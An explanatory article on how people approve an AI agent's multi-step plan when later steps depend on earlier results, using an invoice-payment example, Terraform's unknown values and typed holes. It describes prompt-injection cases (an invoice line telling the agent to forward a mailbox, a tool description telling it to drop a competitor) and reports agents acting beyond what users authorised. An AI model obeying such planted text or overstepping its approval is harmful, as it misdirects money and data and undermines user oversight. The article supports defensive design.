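# Approving an AI agent's multi-step plan when later steps depend on earlier results

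## Why a plan cannot state all its steps in advance

An AI agent is a program in which a language model pursues a user's goal by operating other software. It might search a mailbox, query a database or send a payment. Each of these actions is a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. In the specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software, every tool has a unique name and a schema for the arguments it accepts.

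Tool calls can move money or delete files, so many agents show the user a plan and wait for approval before acting. A plan lists the intended tool calls, with their order and conditions. Up-front approval means consenting to the plan before any step has run. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) use the word "grant" for a delegation of part of the user's authority under stated conditions, and an approved plan works much like a grant. They note that the plan is often incomplete when the user delegates this authority, because the agent may discover a resource or switch tools only after examining intermediate results.

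People give agents jobs that consist of finding something out and then acting on it, and a plan cannot include what the agent has yet to find out. A user who already knew every amount and account number would have little left to delegate. So even if nobody has been careless and the plan on the screen is authentic and unaltered, it does not fully specify what the agent will do, because some of the agent's actions depend on results that do not exist yet.

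### Planning first or choosing step by step

How much of a plan an agent can show in advance depends on its design. Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models*, separate designs that interleave reasoning with action from designs that finish planning before execution starts. The standard interleaved design is ReAct, short for "reason and act", which *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes as the predominant way to build agents. The model writes a thought about its progress, issues one action, receives the tool's output, and repeats these steps until the task ends. It generates each action from the whole history so far. Before the first action runs, the model has not generated any later actions, so a user can approve only the first. The agent can describe what it expects to do afterwards, but it may then choose something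 different.

In the plan-first design, the model writes all the steps before it sees any output, and a second, often simpler component carries them out. An early example, *ReWOO* (2023), reserves a numbered placeholder for the result of each step. Later steps refer to the placeholder wherever they need that result, and the tool's output fills it during the run. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the boss. The assistant plans one call to read the calendar and another to write an email to the boss's address, with the body left blank. The plan includes every tool call, but nobody reading it can see what the email will say.

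According to *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025), a ReAct agent adapts at once to an unexpected output but looks only one step ahead and needs a model call for every action. A written plan makes the run predictable and easy to audit, but it becomes a liability if it is flawed and the agent cannot revise it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends ReAct for exploratory tasks, where each result determines the next step, and planning first for well-defined tasks with a known set of tools. It also describes a hybrid, with a high-level plan and a ReAct loop inside each step. A single line of a hybrid plan, such as "pay the invoice", may cover a dozen tool calls that the agent will choose as it goes, so approvers should be wary of treating the plan as a full list of steps.

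One product can offer both plan approval and step-by-step approval. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a classic side panel in which the browser agent Claude proposes a plan listing the websites it will use and its approach. Once the user approves, Claude works independently within the plan but still checks before sensitive actions and asks before deviating. In the newer panel's manual setting, Claude writes no plan and asks before each action. Microsoft Research's *Magentic-UI, an experimental human-centered web agent*, presents a prototype whose users can edit the plan's steps before accepting it. If the plan proves inadequate during the run, for example because a website is unreachable, the system can write a new one with the user's permission. So even designers who ask users to approve a plan expect later results to change some of it.

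### The invoice example

A company's bookkeeper asks an agent to pay the month's supplier invoices. She expects about 30, averaging €400 each, for a total of about €12,000. The agent proposes six steps. A purchase order is the company's record of what it ordered, from whom and at what price. An invoice matches when its supplier and amount agree with an order. The purchase orders contain no bank details, so the account to pay comes from the invoice.

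| Step | Known at approval | Known only during the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the mailbox | The tool, the search terms, the month | How many messages come back |
| 2. Extract supplier, amount and account | The tool, the three fields to read | Which messages to read, and the three values in each |
| 3. Find the matching purchase order | The tool, the rule for a match | The supplier and amount to look up, and whether an order exists |
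| 4. Pay if it matches | The tool, the company's own account, the condition | Which invoices qualify, the account to pay, the amount |
| 5. Email the supplier a reference | The tool, the standard wording | Whether there is a payment to report, the address, the reference |
| 6. List unmatched invoices | That the list goes to the bookkeeper | Which invoices are on it, if any |

The agent can fully specify only the search in advance. The other steps have run-time arguments, whose values the agent computes during execution from an earlier step's output, and some of these steps may never run. A step is a dependent step if it has a run-time argument or if an earlier step's output determines whether it runs.

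The payment is the riskiest step, but the plan contains neither the payee's account nor the amount. In the calendar example, the plan included the recipient and lacked only the text. The bookkeeper's expectations cannot fill in the missing details, because thirty invoices can average €400 even if one is for €6,000 and the other 29 are for about €207 each. The Model Context Protocol specification advises software to show users a tool's inputs before calling it, to guard against malicious or accidental data leaks. This is sensible, but software cannot do it for the payment step while the bookkeeper is still reading the plan.

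### How a later step depends on an earlier result

The simplest case is value dependence, where a value in one step comes from the output of another. The account number that the agent extracts in step 2 becomes an argument of the payment in step 4. Most such values don't matter to the person approving the plan. In an example from the protocol's specification, a shopping-cart tool returns an identifier, `basket_id`, which the model passes as an argument in later calls. A user loses nothing by approving the plan without knowing that identifier. An account number is also a string that one tool returns and another accepts, but it determines who gets the money.

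Under control dependence, an earlier output determines whether a step runs, or how often. The extraction runs once per message, and the payment runs only for invoices that match. Since each invoice may or may not match, 30 invoices allow 2³⁰ different sets of payments, more than a billion, and the figure of 30 is itself a guess. A plan can therefore state the rule for selecting payments, but not which payments will be made.

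In new-step dependence, the agent adds steps after seeing an output. Suppose one supplier's email has a link to a customer portal instead of an attached invoice. The agent could stay within its plan by putting that supplier on the unmatched list. Or it could open the portal, log in and download the invoice, three tool calls that the bookkeeper has never seen in any form. With value and control dependence, she could at least see the blanks in the plan.

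Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, call such tasks "context-dependent tasks" and define them as those where the action at step *t* must be a function of the observation returned at step *t* − 1. The invoice run reaches back further, since the payment uses an account number from two steps earlier. Their task types fit the same division. Filling in a parameter, or calculating a minimum or maximum of some results, gives value dependence; an if-else decision gives control dependence; and when a user tells an agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the file supplies new steps. They judged 34 of 41 published defences against attacks on agents unable to support such tasks, because those defences hold the agent strictly to the user's own prompt. This is safe, but it prevents the agent from paying an invoice if the user hasn't typed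 in the amount.

### Where a bad value comes from

A run can follow the plan exactly and still go wrong. For example, the agent might be about to pay €400 to an account the company has never paid before. The invoice matched a purchase order, but that match doesn't depend on the account number.

A step's result may be correct but unexpected, for example because the supplier has changed banks. Such surprises are routine in any run that takes time or involves other people's records. Zhou and Zhang mention a contact who changes after approval, which can invalidate a message already waiting to be sent. In the invoice run, step 5 might send its payment reference to somebody who has left the supplier.

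The account number may also be wrong because of a model's error. For example, the invoice may be correct, but the agent may have copied a different supplier's account number from further down the same email thread. Models also make mistakes in the plan itself. Del Rosario and colleagues warn of "convincingly wrong" plans, which are plausible and well structured but rest on faulty logic, and which mislead even expert reviewers. One example would be a plan that treated the supplier's name alone as a match. The bookkeeper might catch that mistake when she reads the plan, but she cannot catch the wrong account number then because the agent has not yet copied it.

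The last possibility is that an attacker chose the number. The cause matters because different causes need different checks. Comparing the payment with the invoice exposes the model's error, since the two numbers differ, but it does not catch an attacker's false number that is already on the invoice. To catch that, the bookkeeper needs a source the attacker does not control, such as the supplier's entry in her own accounts. She also needs to know the number's provenance, the record of which sources it came from.

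The best-known way to attack an agent through data is prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to change what the agent does by planting text in data it reads. The text is usually an instruction, such as a line in small print on an invoice telling the agent to forward the whole mailbox to an outside address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues explain that planning first protects against this because the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads the invoice, so the instruction cannot add a call. But planted text can still alter what goes into the planned calls, such as the body of the email to the boss. In *The Devil is in the Context*, Chang, Nikolić and colleagues (2026) also distinguish attacks that manipulate the selection of tools from those that manipulate only their content. In one of their examples, an instruction hidden in an invoice makes the agent report a total of $50 instead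 of $500. They add that a payment call the user fully expected can still send the money to an unauthorised account.

An attacker can do that without planting any instructions. Suppose he learns that the company has ordered €400 worth of paper from a regular supplier. He sends an invoice with the right name, the right amount and his own account number. The search finds it, the model extracts all three fields correctly, the purchase order matches, and the agent pays him. A filter that looks for planted instructions finds nothing, and the bookkeeper approved every tool call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that collects invoice files. They note that a malicious file could trick the model into classifying it as an invoice, but the attacker could get the same result by supplying an actual invoice.

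Whether the forged invoice counts as prompt injection depends partly on the definition. Chang and colleagues classify attacks by the instruction they inject, and the invoice contains none. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) has a term that fits better, the data-flow attack, which feeds an agent wrong values within an otherwise legitimate workflow. A control-flow attack, by contrast, changes the agent's actions. The paper treats data-flow attacks as a known limitation of defences that protect only the control flow.

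An experiment by Wang and colleagues supports this, at least for one model. They tested eight defences on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. Two of them, Progent and Melon, cut the success rate to nearly zero for attacks that switched the agent to a different tool. The same two did little better than no defence against attacks that changed an argument, faked the facts behind an if-else decision or distorted a calculation. These defences checked whether a tool was allowed, and a payment to a false account uses an allowed tool. GPT-4o-mini is a small, old model, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current agents, but this explanation is more likely to apply to them.

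### What can follow the first approval

The bookkeeper who accepts the six steps has therefore not yet agreed to pay any particular account. The designer of the approval scheme has to decide how the bookkeeper, or a rule she has set, will handle the actual values. Some of this work can happen before the run, by checking the plan against every result its steps might return. One technique for this is information-flow control, which labels data by trust and secrecy and blocks actions that the labels do not permit.

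Re-approval means asking for consent again during the run, once the actual values are known. For example, the agent shows the bookkeeper the account and the amount before it pays. A parameter envelope is a set of approved limits on run-time arguments, such as at most €1,000 per payment, at most €15,000 in total, or only accounts on a given list.

Agents also depart from their plans, and even when an agent follows its plan, the results can differ from the expectations stated in it. Both kinds of difference are called divergences. For example, a run might find 45 invoices when the approved plan gave about 30. A divergence shows up in the trace, which is the sequence of tool calls, arguments and results from one run. A halt then uses a mechanism outside the model to stop the run until a person decides what happens next.

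## Writing the plan so that the dependencies can be seen

The table of the bookkeeper's six steps has a column for what the agent learns only during the run, but the column doesn't show where each missing value will come from. She needs to know that before she can decide which values to look at again and which to ignore. The agent can usually tell her in advance. For example, it can say that it will copy the account number from the invoice, even though nobody knows the number yet.

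### Preparing the plan

To make the dependencies visible, the agent, or the software that formats its plan, should do the following:

1. Name every output. The search returns `messages`, for instance, and a payment returns `payment`. If an output has several parts, name those too.
2. Write each run-time argument as a reference to a named output, such as `invoice.account`.
3. Write out conditions and loops: what the agent tests, what it does if the test fails, and over which items it repeats a step.
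4. Mark each argument as fixed (the agent wrote the value into the plan), supplied by the user (it comes from the request or the user's settings) or computed (a run-time argument).

Naming the parts of an output lets a later step refer to one of them before the output exists. In the plan format of *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* (2026), a later call can refer to an earlier result, but to read a field inside that result, the agent has to look at it and plan again. An agent using such a format could not write "pay the account on the invoice" in advance, so an ordinary blank to be filled in later would become a step that the agent has yet to plan.

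Some formats record dependencies only between whole steps. In *SPIN* (2026), each task has a description, an assigned agent, an expected output and a list of the earlier tasks it depends on. Software can check the structure of such a plan before it runs, but in the invoice example the list would show only that step 4, the payment, depends on steps 2 and 3. A reader could easily assume that step 3 had checked everything step 4 uses. References for each argument prevent that mistake.

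### The invoice plan in prose and in structured form

An agent might present the invoice plan like this:

> I'll search your mailbox for November's supplier invoices and read the supplier, amount and account from each. I'll find the matching purchase order, pay the invoices that match from the company account, and email each supplier a payment reference. Then I'll send you a list of any that didn't match.

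This is clear and accurate, and most people would approve it. Here is the same plan in structured form:

```
messages = search_mail(
    words = "invoice"                         fixed
    month = "2026-11"                         user )

for each message in messages:

    invoice = model_extracts(
        from   = message                      computed
        fields = supplier, amount, account    fixed )

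    order = find_order(
        supplier = invoice.supplier           computed
        amount   = invoice.amount             computed )

    if order exists:
        payment = pay(
            from   = company account          user
            to     = invoice.account          computed
            amount = invoice.amount           computed )
        if payment succeeded:
            send_mail(
                to   = message.sender         computed
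                text = standard wording       fixed
                ref  = payment.reference      computed )
    else:
        add invoice to unmatched

send_mail(
    to   = bookkeeper                         user
    text = unmatched                          computed )
```

Eight of the 14 arguments are computed, and several come from sources that a reader would not expect from the prose. From "Pay the invoices that match", a reader cannot tell that the match does not cover the account number. In the structured plan, the reader can see that `invoice.account` goes directly into the payment without passing through `find_order`.

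"Email each supplier" hides a similar problem. The bookkeeper will probably assume that the agent uses the address in the company's records, but the step refers to `message.sender`. If somebody has forged the invoice, the forger receives the confirmation, while the real supplier hears nothing and has no early reason to complain.

The loop hides a dependency between one invoice and the next. Suppliers' reminders often include a second copy of the invoice. No step in the plan marks an order as paid, so unless the payment tool does this itself, `find_order` will return the same order for the second copy and the agent will pay twice. The condition should be "if order exists and the agent has not already paid it", which makes each payment depend on the earlier ones.

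The choice between two references can matter even when they usually give the same value. If the invoice must match the order exactly, `invoice.amount` and `order.amount` are equal. But if the rule allows a 5% difference and every supplier adds 5% to its invoices, paying `invoice.amount` would cost the company an extra €600 on €12,000 of orders. Paying `order.amount` would avoid this, because that figure comes from the company's own records.

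The name `model_extracts` also shows the reader that a language model will extract the account number from an email and may get it wrong. The plan language of *SPA* (2026) has a separate type of step for such work, which a model without tools carries out.

### Meijer's proposal: write the whole program first

A plan with named outputs, references, conditions and loops is a program. Erik Meijer, a computer scientist who has worked on programming languages at Microsoft and Meta, proposes requiring agents to write such a program before they can act.

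Meijer arrived at this while working on a different problem, that models ignored the results of their tools. In an example from his *From Function Frustrations to Framework Flexibility* (2025), a calculator tool wrongly returns 0 for 1 + 2, and the model answers 3 anyway. He solved this by giving every tool an extra argument that names its result. The model requests 1 + 2 under the name `@Sum`. Software outside the model stores the value and returns only the name, so to double the result the model has to write 2 × `@Sum`. A model that can use names this way can also write later calls before any values exist.

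In Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (2025), the model writes the whole workflow as a structured file. Each tool step has a description, a tool, its arguments, a name for its result and a pointer to the next step. If a user asks for a summary of her emails, one step stores its result as `emails_fetched` and the next takes `emails_fetched` as its argument. Nothing runs until software has verified the file against security rules. The software can also turn the file into prose that includes the names, so the user can follow each value from step to step without reading code.

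Software should generate this prose from the tool names and arguments. Meijer describes a user who asks an agent to delete two files, `foo.txt` and `bar.txt`. The model may decide that deleting everything that matches `*.txt` is more efficient because the workflow is shorter. In his example file, the step's description still mentions only the two files, but the argument is `*.txt`. Although this argument is fixed and known in advance, somebody who read only the model's description would approve the deletion of every text file. The approval display should therefore show the arguments themselves and treat the model's description as a comment.

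AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026), a write-up of a conference talk, reports Meijer's later argument that designers should stop making such languages for people, because machines write the programs, prove them safe and run them. This is reasonable for a rule that software can check, such as "delete no files". But the bookkeeper has to judge whether to trust a supplier's new bank account, and she needs an accurate translation of the program to do so.

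Writing everything in advance may also make agents worse at their tasks. Meijer expects the opposite, because planning in code seems to help models reason, but he acknowledges that nobody had formally measured the effect. *Capability-Grounded Agentic Planning* provides some evidence against him. It tested LLMCompiler, in which a model writes a graph of calls and a scheduler runs each call once its inputs are available. LLMCompiler's lower success rates were associated with invalid model outputs, incorrect arguments and turns that ended before the agent had made all the required calls. These are partly faults of one system, so they don't settle the question.

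### How Terraform shows values it cannot know yet

Engineers have long approved plans with blanks in them. Terraform is a tool for changing computer infrastructure, such as servers and networks. An engineer describes the infrastructure she wants, and Terraform shows her a plan of the necessary changes. In the usual workflow, it changes nothing until she approves the plan.

Suppose she wants a new server and a web address that points to it. The cloud company assigns the server's IP address when it creates the server, so Terraform cannot display the address beforehand. In simplified form, the plan looks like this:

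```
+ server "web"
    size   = "small"
    ip     = (known after apply)

+ dns_record "www"
    name   = "www.example.com"
    target = (known after apply)
```

"Apply" is Terraform's word for carrying out the plan. *References to Named Values*, part of the documentation from Terraform's developer, HashiCorp, explains that unknown values spread through calculations, so a known number plus an unknown number is unknown. Here the record's target is unknown because it refers to the server's IP address. Terraform also infers from such references which objects depend on which, so the engineer does not have to list the dependencies separately.

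An approver cannot tell from the plan that the web address will point to the new server, because the two blanks look identical. An agent's plan should print the reference beside the mark, for example `invoice.account (known after extraction)`.

Terraform's treatment of these blanks after approval is more useful to copy. HashiCorp's *Terraform Resource Instance Change Lifecycle* describes two rounds of planning. The first produces the plan that the user approves. During the apply stage, Terraform plans each change again with the inputs filled in by earlier changes, and compares the two versions. Any value known in the first plan must be the same in the second, but an unknown value may become any value of the right type, or stay unknown until the cloud company decides it. Terraform then makes the change and applies the same test to the outcome.

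If a known value has changed, Terraform reports an error. It also does not allow the kind of action to change after approval, for example from updating a server to deleting and recreating it. HashiCorp exempts plug-ins built with its original development kit from some of the error messages. But the principle is sound, and an agent's approval scheme could adopt it by treating every value shown in the plan as binding.

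The other half of the rule gives much weaker protection. If an account number only has to be "text" and an amount only has to be a "number", any account number and any positive amount will satisfy the rule. Under Terraform's rule alone, the bookkeeper's approval would fix the tool and the company's own account, but it would allow a payment of any size to anyone. Checking only the type is usually tolerable for a server's IP address, which the engineer's own cloud company assigns, but an account number that arrives by email deserves more suspicion.

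Terraform is stricter about loops. According to HashiCorp's *for_each reference*, Terraform returns an error unless the set of items a loop runs over is known before any operation on remote systems. An engineer can approve a server with an unknown address, but not an unknown number of servers. The invoice plan would fail this test because the search determines how many times the loop runs.

Terraform gets around the problem in two ways. First, it reads existing data during planning if it knows the details of the query. This turns some unknowns into ordinary values before anyone has to approve them. The invoice agent could similarly search the mailbox and extract the fields first, then present a plan with 30 actual payments. It would need permission to read the mailbox, and it should commit to its sequence of tools before reading, or an instruction planted in the mailbox could influence the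 plan.

The other way is to split the plan. HashiCorp's *Review deployment runs* describes this for Stacks, a feature of its hosted service that manages groups of connected infrastructure. The service defers changes that depend on objects that don't exist yet, and tells the approver that it has done so. After the approver accepts the rest of the plan, the service carries it out and creates a follow-up plan, repeating the process until a new plan contains no changes. By default, the service automatically approves only plans without changes. In 2024 HashiCorp also added an experimental option to Terraform itself that permits loops of unknown length.

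### Reserving a place for steps the agent cannot choose yet

References to earlier results work for value and control dependence, where the agent knows what it will do with a result. Under new-step dependence, the agent doesn't yet know what it will do with the result, so the plan will be incomplete whatever notation it uses.

Suppose the bank returns one of November's payments, and the bookkeeper asks the agent to find out why and fix the problem. The agent can plan to read the bank's notice, and it should write the foreseeable reasons for the return into the plan as conditions. If the supplier has closed the account, somebody will have to get new details, and if the bank has stopped the payment for a fraud check, somebody will have to answer its questions. The notice may also give a reason that neither the agent nor the bookkeeper thought of, and the plan can only include a placeholder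 for that case.

Pact, a programming language for agent workflows, treats plans as programs, with requests to people, tool calls and the model's reasoning as expressions in the language. The model can also generate parts of the program's structure during the run. For example, a tool call might return a new workflow that runs as a subroutine, or a policy that restricts later operations. When the model generates a new part, Pact validates it against the surrounding program. This can establish that a new workflow fits, but a person who approved the original program still won't have seen that workflow.

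*LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes more precisely what a program can specify about a missing part. It uses a "typed hole", a placeholder that contains a task in ordinary language and the type of result the surrounding program needs. When the run reaches the hole, the model writes code to fill it. A compiler checks that the code returns the right type and uses only the tools and data available at that point, and rejects the whole piece if any part fails. In one example, the model has to subtract 50 from a balance of 100 and return the new number. Its code would subtract the 50 but return a sentence, so the compiler rejects it before it runs and the balance stays at 100.

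This flexibility need not reduce performance. With a capable model, LACUNA solved 76% of 392 tasks on τ²-bench, a test of tool-using agents, about as many as the baseline agent. But the compiler would accept a payment to a forger's account if the payment tool was available in the hole and the account number had the right type.

The code in a hole can contain further holes, and Zhao and colleagues note that the program doesn't limit the depth of this nesting unless the designer sets a cap. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), generated code can also call the agent again, and the parent's policy applies to the new call. A reserved place in an agent's plan needs the same rule, so that the agent cannot gain permissions by postponing a decision twice.

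A dishonest label for the returned payment would be "Resolve the problem and resend the payment". It looks like a single step, but it stands for a plan that nobody has written. An honest label would be closer to this:

```
RESERVED: the agent has not chosen these steps yet
    Needed if:    bank_notice fits none of the listed cases
    Purpose:      get the returned payment to the supplier
    May read:     bank notices, purchase orders, this supplier's emails
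    May not:      pay, send email or change any record
    Must return:  a list of proposed steps, with their arguments
    Approval now: covers the reading, not the proposed steps
```

Like a typed hole, the label includes the task, the expected result, and the available tools and data. A person also needs to know why the steps are missing and how far her consent extends, so the label includes both.

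The line "may not pay" is true only if software outside the model withholds the payment tool while the agent works on this part. In GitHub's Agentic Workflows, a system for running agents on software projects, the plan specifies each stage's permissions, the data it produces and how later stages may use that data. The agent can read from GitHub, but a separate trusted component holds any change it proposes to a project instead of applying it immediately. For the returned payment, a similar component would hold the proposed steps until the bookkeeper decided on them.

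## Deciding what the first approval covers

Only the reserved steps have a label showing how far the bookkeeper's approval extends. For the rest of the plan, she and the agent's designer may have different ideas of what she allowed by clicking "Approve", and neither will notice until a result surprises one of them.

### Four readings of "I approve this plan"

Under the exact-steps reading, she has approved only the calls whose arguments she could read. In the invoice plan, that is the mailbox search, and the agent must ask before doing anything else. Nobody can later tell her she agreed to something she hadn't seen. Software can also enforce this reading by storing the approved arguments and comparing them with the ones the agent is about to use. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), which tested the frameworks that developers use to run agents, found that OpenAI's Agents SDK does this for single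 calls and rejects a resumed run whose arguments differ. Two other frameworks, LangGraph and Agno, use whatever arguments are in their stored state when the run resumes. The drawback of the exact-steps reading is that the agent has to ask many questions. If all 30 invoices match, 121 steps follow the search, and each has a run-time argument.

Under the procedure reading, she has approved the steps as written, whatever values they produce. She accepted the rule "pay if it matches" because she didn't want to look at every invoice, and an agent that applies it is doing as she asked. The agent doesn't have to guess what she would have wanted, so anybody with the plan and the trace can check whether the run stayed within the approval. She can fix the rule if it gives a bad result.

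Under the expected-values reading, the bookkeeper has approved the procedure for the values she had reason to expect. People approve plans with a likely outcome in mind. She set no upper limit because she was thinking of 30 ordinary invoices, and she would be astonished to hear that she had agreed to pay €160,000.

*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this reading a theoretical basis in presuppositions, the claims that a request takes for granted. Someone who asks an agent to cancel "the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" presupposes that there is only one. Under the paper's standard, the agent may act only if, for each presupposition, it has seen that the claim holds, the user has settled the matter when asked, or the agent tells the user about the doubt while she can still undo the action. The bookkeeper's request presupposes that the account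 on each invoice belongs to the supplier. She can't easily undo a payment, so the agent has to check the accounts or ask her before it pays.

Under the goal reading, she has approved anything that gets the month's suppliers paid. She cares about that result, and the six steps are only the agent's first idea of how to achieve it. Plans fail for trivial reasons, such as a renamed folder, and an agent that stops every time saves her little work. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* that users cannot specify every permission before a task begins, because new sub-goals emerge and outside conditions change during the run.

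Treating the first approval as covering the goal is risky because two routes to the same goal can have different side effects. Zhou and Zhang point out that permission for one route doesn't necessarily cover another, and that completing the task doesn't prove that the agent stayed within its authority. A designer who takes this approach therefore needs a way to check a revised plan against the approved task.

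### Testing the readings on the invoice run

In an ordinary month, how the agent interprets the first approval affects only how often it asks for another. The table shows what it does in five less typical cases.

| What happens | Exact steps | Procedure | Expected values | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A regular supplier's invoice has a new bank account | Asks | Pays | Asks | Pays if the account is really the supplier's |
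| The search finds 400 invoices instead of 30 | Asks about each | Pays all that match | Asks | Pays all that the company owes |
| One invoice is for €9,000 and matches an order | Asks | Pays | Asks, unless she knew of the order | Pays |
| The payment tool fails and another is available | Asks | Stops | Stops | Uses the other tool |
| 45 invoices of €600 each come to €27,000 | Asks about each | Pays | Asks, if she expected a total | Pays |

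The goal reading gives the right answer about the changed account, but the agent cannot work out what that answer is, because a genuine change of bank and a competent forgery can look identical in the mailbox and the purchase orders. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent will act without asking equally often in two situations if everything it may read is the same in both. Adding a cautious line to the prompt doesn't help, because it changes the agent's behaviour equally in both. The agent has to check the company's accounts, and if the account number there is different, the bookkeeper can phone the supplier.

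A test of a similar remedy used tau-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, with an added second customer who had the same name and postcode as the person making the request. When the lookup returned the second customer first, older agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. When the lookup asked for the customer's street and returned an account only if the street matched, task completion stayed close to its level without the second customer.

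The 400 invoices may have a harmless explanation, such as a merger that doubled the number of suppliers and a backlog from the summer. But they may also include hundreds of reminders, in which case the agent could follow the procedure and still pay for the same order several times, which would not serve the goal.

The €9,000 invoice shows a weakness in the phrase "reason to expect". Suppose a colleague ordered a large printer and recorded the order properly. The bookkeeper could have known about it, so in one sense she had reason to expect the invoice, even though it will surprise her. It would be a mistake to let the agent make that argument for her. A designer should use the expectations she has stated or confirmed, since answering a needless question about a printer takes only a minute.

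If the agent replaces the payment tool after a timeout, it may pay the supplier twice, although this change looks like the most harmless of the five cases. A timeout doesn't show whether the first payment went through, and Zhou and Zhang warn that a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown. If the agent switches from a bank transfer to a card service, the bank's check for duplicates won't catch the second payment. The card service may also charge a fee that the bookkeeper never saw.

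In the last case, even the exact-steps reading gives poor protection. The bookkeeper answers 45 questions, each about an unremarkable €600, and is never shown the €27,000 total. Only a running total, or an approved limit on it, would alert her.

The expected-values reading comes closest to what she would want in all five cases, provided that somebody writes her expectations down. Telling the agent about them doesn't reliably enforce them. In one group of tasks, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues asked 27 older agents to do things like delete a folder that still had a file in it. The agents went ahead in 67% of runs. When the user added a false statement such as "It is empty", the rate fell to 28%, because the agents treated the statement as something to check. In another group, the search showed one matching record but reported that there were two. Adding "There is only one" raised the rate of going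 ahead from 65% to 78% among 18 agents. Since a stated expectation can make an agent more or less careful, software outside the model should compare the results with her expectations.

### What a human agent may assume

Courts have faced the same question about people. In the law of agency, an agent acts on behalf of a principal, as an employee does when ordering supplies for an employer. The agent's actual authority is what the principal has allowed, not what an outsider might think the principal has allowed.

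The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Agency* (1958) is an influential summary of American law. Under its section 33, agents may do only what they can reasonably infer that the principal wants, given the principal's words and conduct and the facts that they know or should know when they act. What an agent learns partway through a plan can therefore change what the agent is authorised to do. For example, an instruction from Monday doesn't authorise a payment on Thursday if the clerk learns on Wednesday that the supplier has gone bankrupt.

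This rule falls between the expected-values and goal readings. If the bank's website is down, a clerk could probably make the transfer at a branch, but he would hardly infer that he may borrow the money elsewhere. The rule also covers doubt about what an instruction means. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues quote a comment in the same Restatement about an agent who "should realize the possibility of conflicting interpretations" of an instruction. Such an agent ordinarily has no authority to act. A clerk who finds 400 invoices when his employer mentioned 30 should ask first.

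The comparison helps explain what the bookkeeper means, but it fails as a method of control. A court hears evidence from both sides after the event, then decides whether an inference was reasonable and who bears the loss. An approval scheme has to work before the money leaves the account, and software can't test whether an inference is "reasonable". A clerk also has a motive to ask, because if he oversteps he may have to compensate his employer or lose his job, whereas an AI agent has no money or job to lose.

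The legal rule also assumes that agents notice what a sensible person would notice. In the Sophia Silva task and 15 others like it, 23 of 36 older models acted in more than half of their runs even though the search had shown a second match. Adding a line to the prompt that limited the agent to what the user's words authorised cut the average rate from 54% to 9%, but it also made the models hesitate when there was only one match. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra always opened the second record and never acted, so the newest models may satisfy this part of the legal standard when there is a warning sign. When the search returned one record with no sign of another, they acted in 93% to 100% of runs, as a sensible clerk would have.

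### The approval as a set of traces

To enforce a reading, a designer has to turn it into a rule about runs. Let *x* stand for all the results that are unknown at approval, including the outputs of any models that the plan calls. Once *x* is fixed, the plan produces one trace, τ(*x*). The plan as a whole stands for the set *T* of all the traces it could produce, including runs that stop partway. An approval covers a subset *A* of *T*:

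```
T = { τ(x) : x is a possible combination of results }

exact steps:       A = the traces in T that go no further
                       than the search
procedure:         A = T
expected values:   A = { τ(x) : x is in E }
                       E = results she had reason to expect
```

The goal reading doesn't fit this scheme, because somebody who approves whatever serves the goal is approving a set that only partly overlaps with *T*, the plan's traces. That set can include a run that switches to another payment tool, which is not in *T*, and it excludes a payment to a forger, which is in *T* but does nothing for the goal. Under this reading, the plan on the screen is only an example of what the agent might do.

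With re-approval, *A* starts small and grows during the run as the bookkeeper sees and accepts actual values. A parameter envelope fixes *A* at the start by setting conditions on the arguments. For example, *A* could be all traces in *T* where no payment exceeds €1,000. A halt stops the run before a call that would take it outside *A*.

The software doing this must decide whether the run would still be in *A* using only the trace so far, the call the agent is about to make, and any records it may consult. It can check "no payment over €1,000" but not "no payment to a forger", because nothing in the trace identifies a forger. The designer has to replace the second rule with one the software can check by looking something up, such as "only accounts in the company's records". This rule excludes some honest suppliers who have changed banks, and it still admits a forger whose account got into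 the records earlier. The approved set therefore only approximates what the bookkeeper wants, and she should know where it is too strict and where it is too lenient.

### ACE: approving a plan before choosing the tools

A plan can leave the tools open as well as the values. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes a system whose plan is a hard constraint on the possible traces, although the model that writes the plan has never seen the list of installed tools. ACE stands for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, the system's three stages.

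In the first stage, a model reads only the user's request and invents the tools the task would need. Each of these "abstract apps" has a name, a description, and input and output types. For a request to load and summarise a document, the model invents `DocumentLoader` and `TextSummarizer` and writes a short program that passes the output of the first to the second. The program may contain conditions and loops.

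In the second stage, another model decides which installed tools could do the job of each abstract app. Software rejects any combination of tools that would send data where the user's labels forbid it. Among the rest, it prefers one that needs fewer privileges, such as access to files or the network. The third stage runs the completed plan, with each tool in an isolated environment.

ACE hides the tools from the first model because a tool's description can carry an attack. In one example, a user wants to compare taxi fares, and the description of one fare calculator includes an instruction to leave out its competitor. The first model can't follow that instruction because it never sees the description. In 1,054 test cases with instructions planted in tool outputs, ACE never ran an attacker's tool. It completed about 75% of the users' tasks with GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old models,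 and failed to match the right tool in about 18% of cases.

ACE checks its plans with software. If a person approved the abstract plan at the end of the first stage, the set *T* would contain every trace that any permitted choice of tools could produce. She would rarely mind which document loader ACE chose. For a payment, however, she would have agreed to "a tool that pays", and ACE does not consider price when choosing one. If two payment services need the same privileges, ACE picks between them at random, even if one charges a 3% fee. An approver should therefore wait until the second stage to approve any step that moves money, so that she can see the chosen tool.

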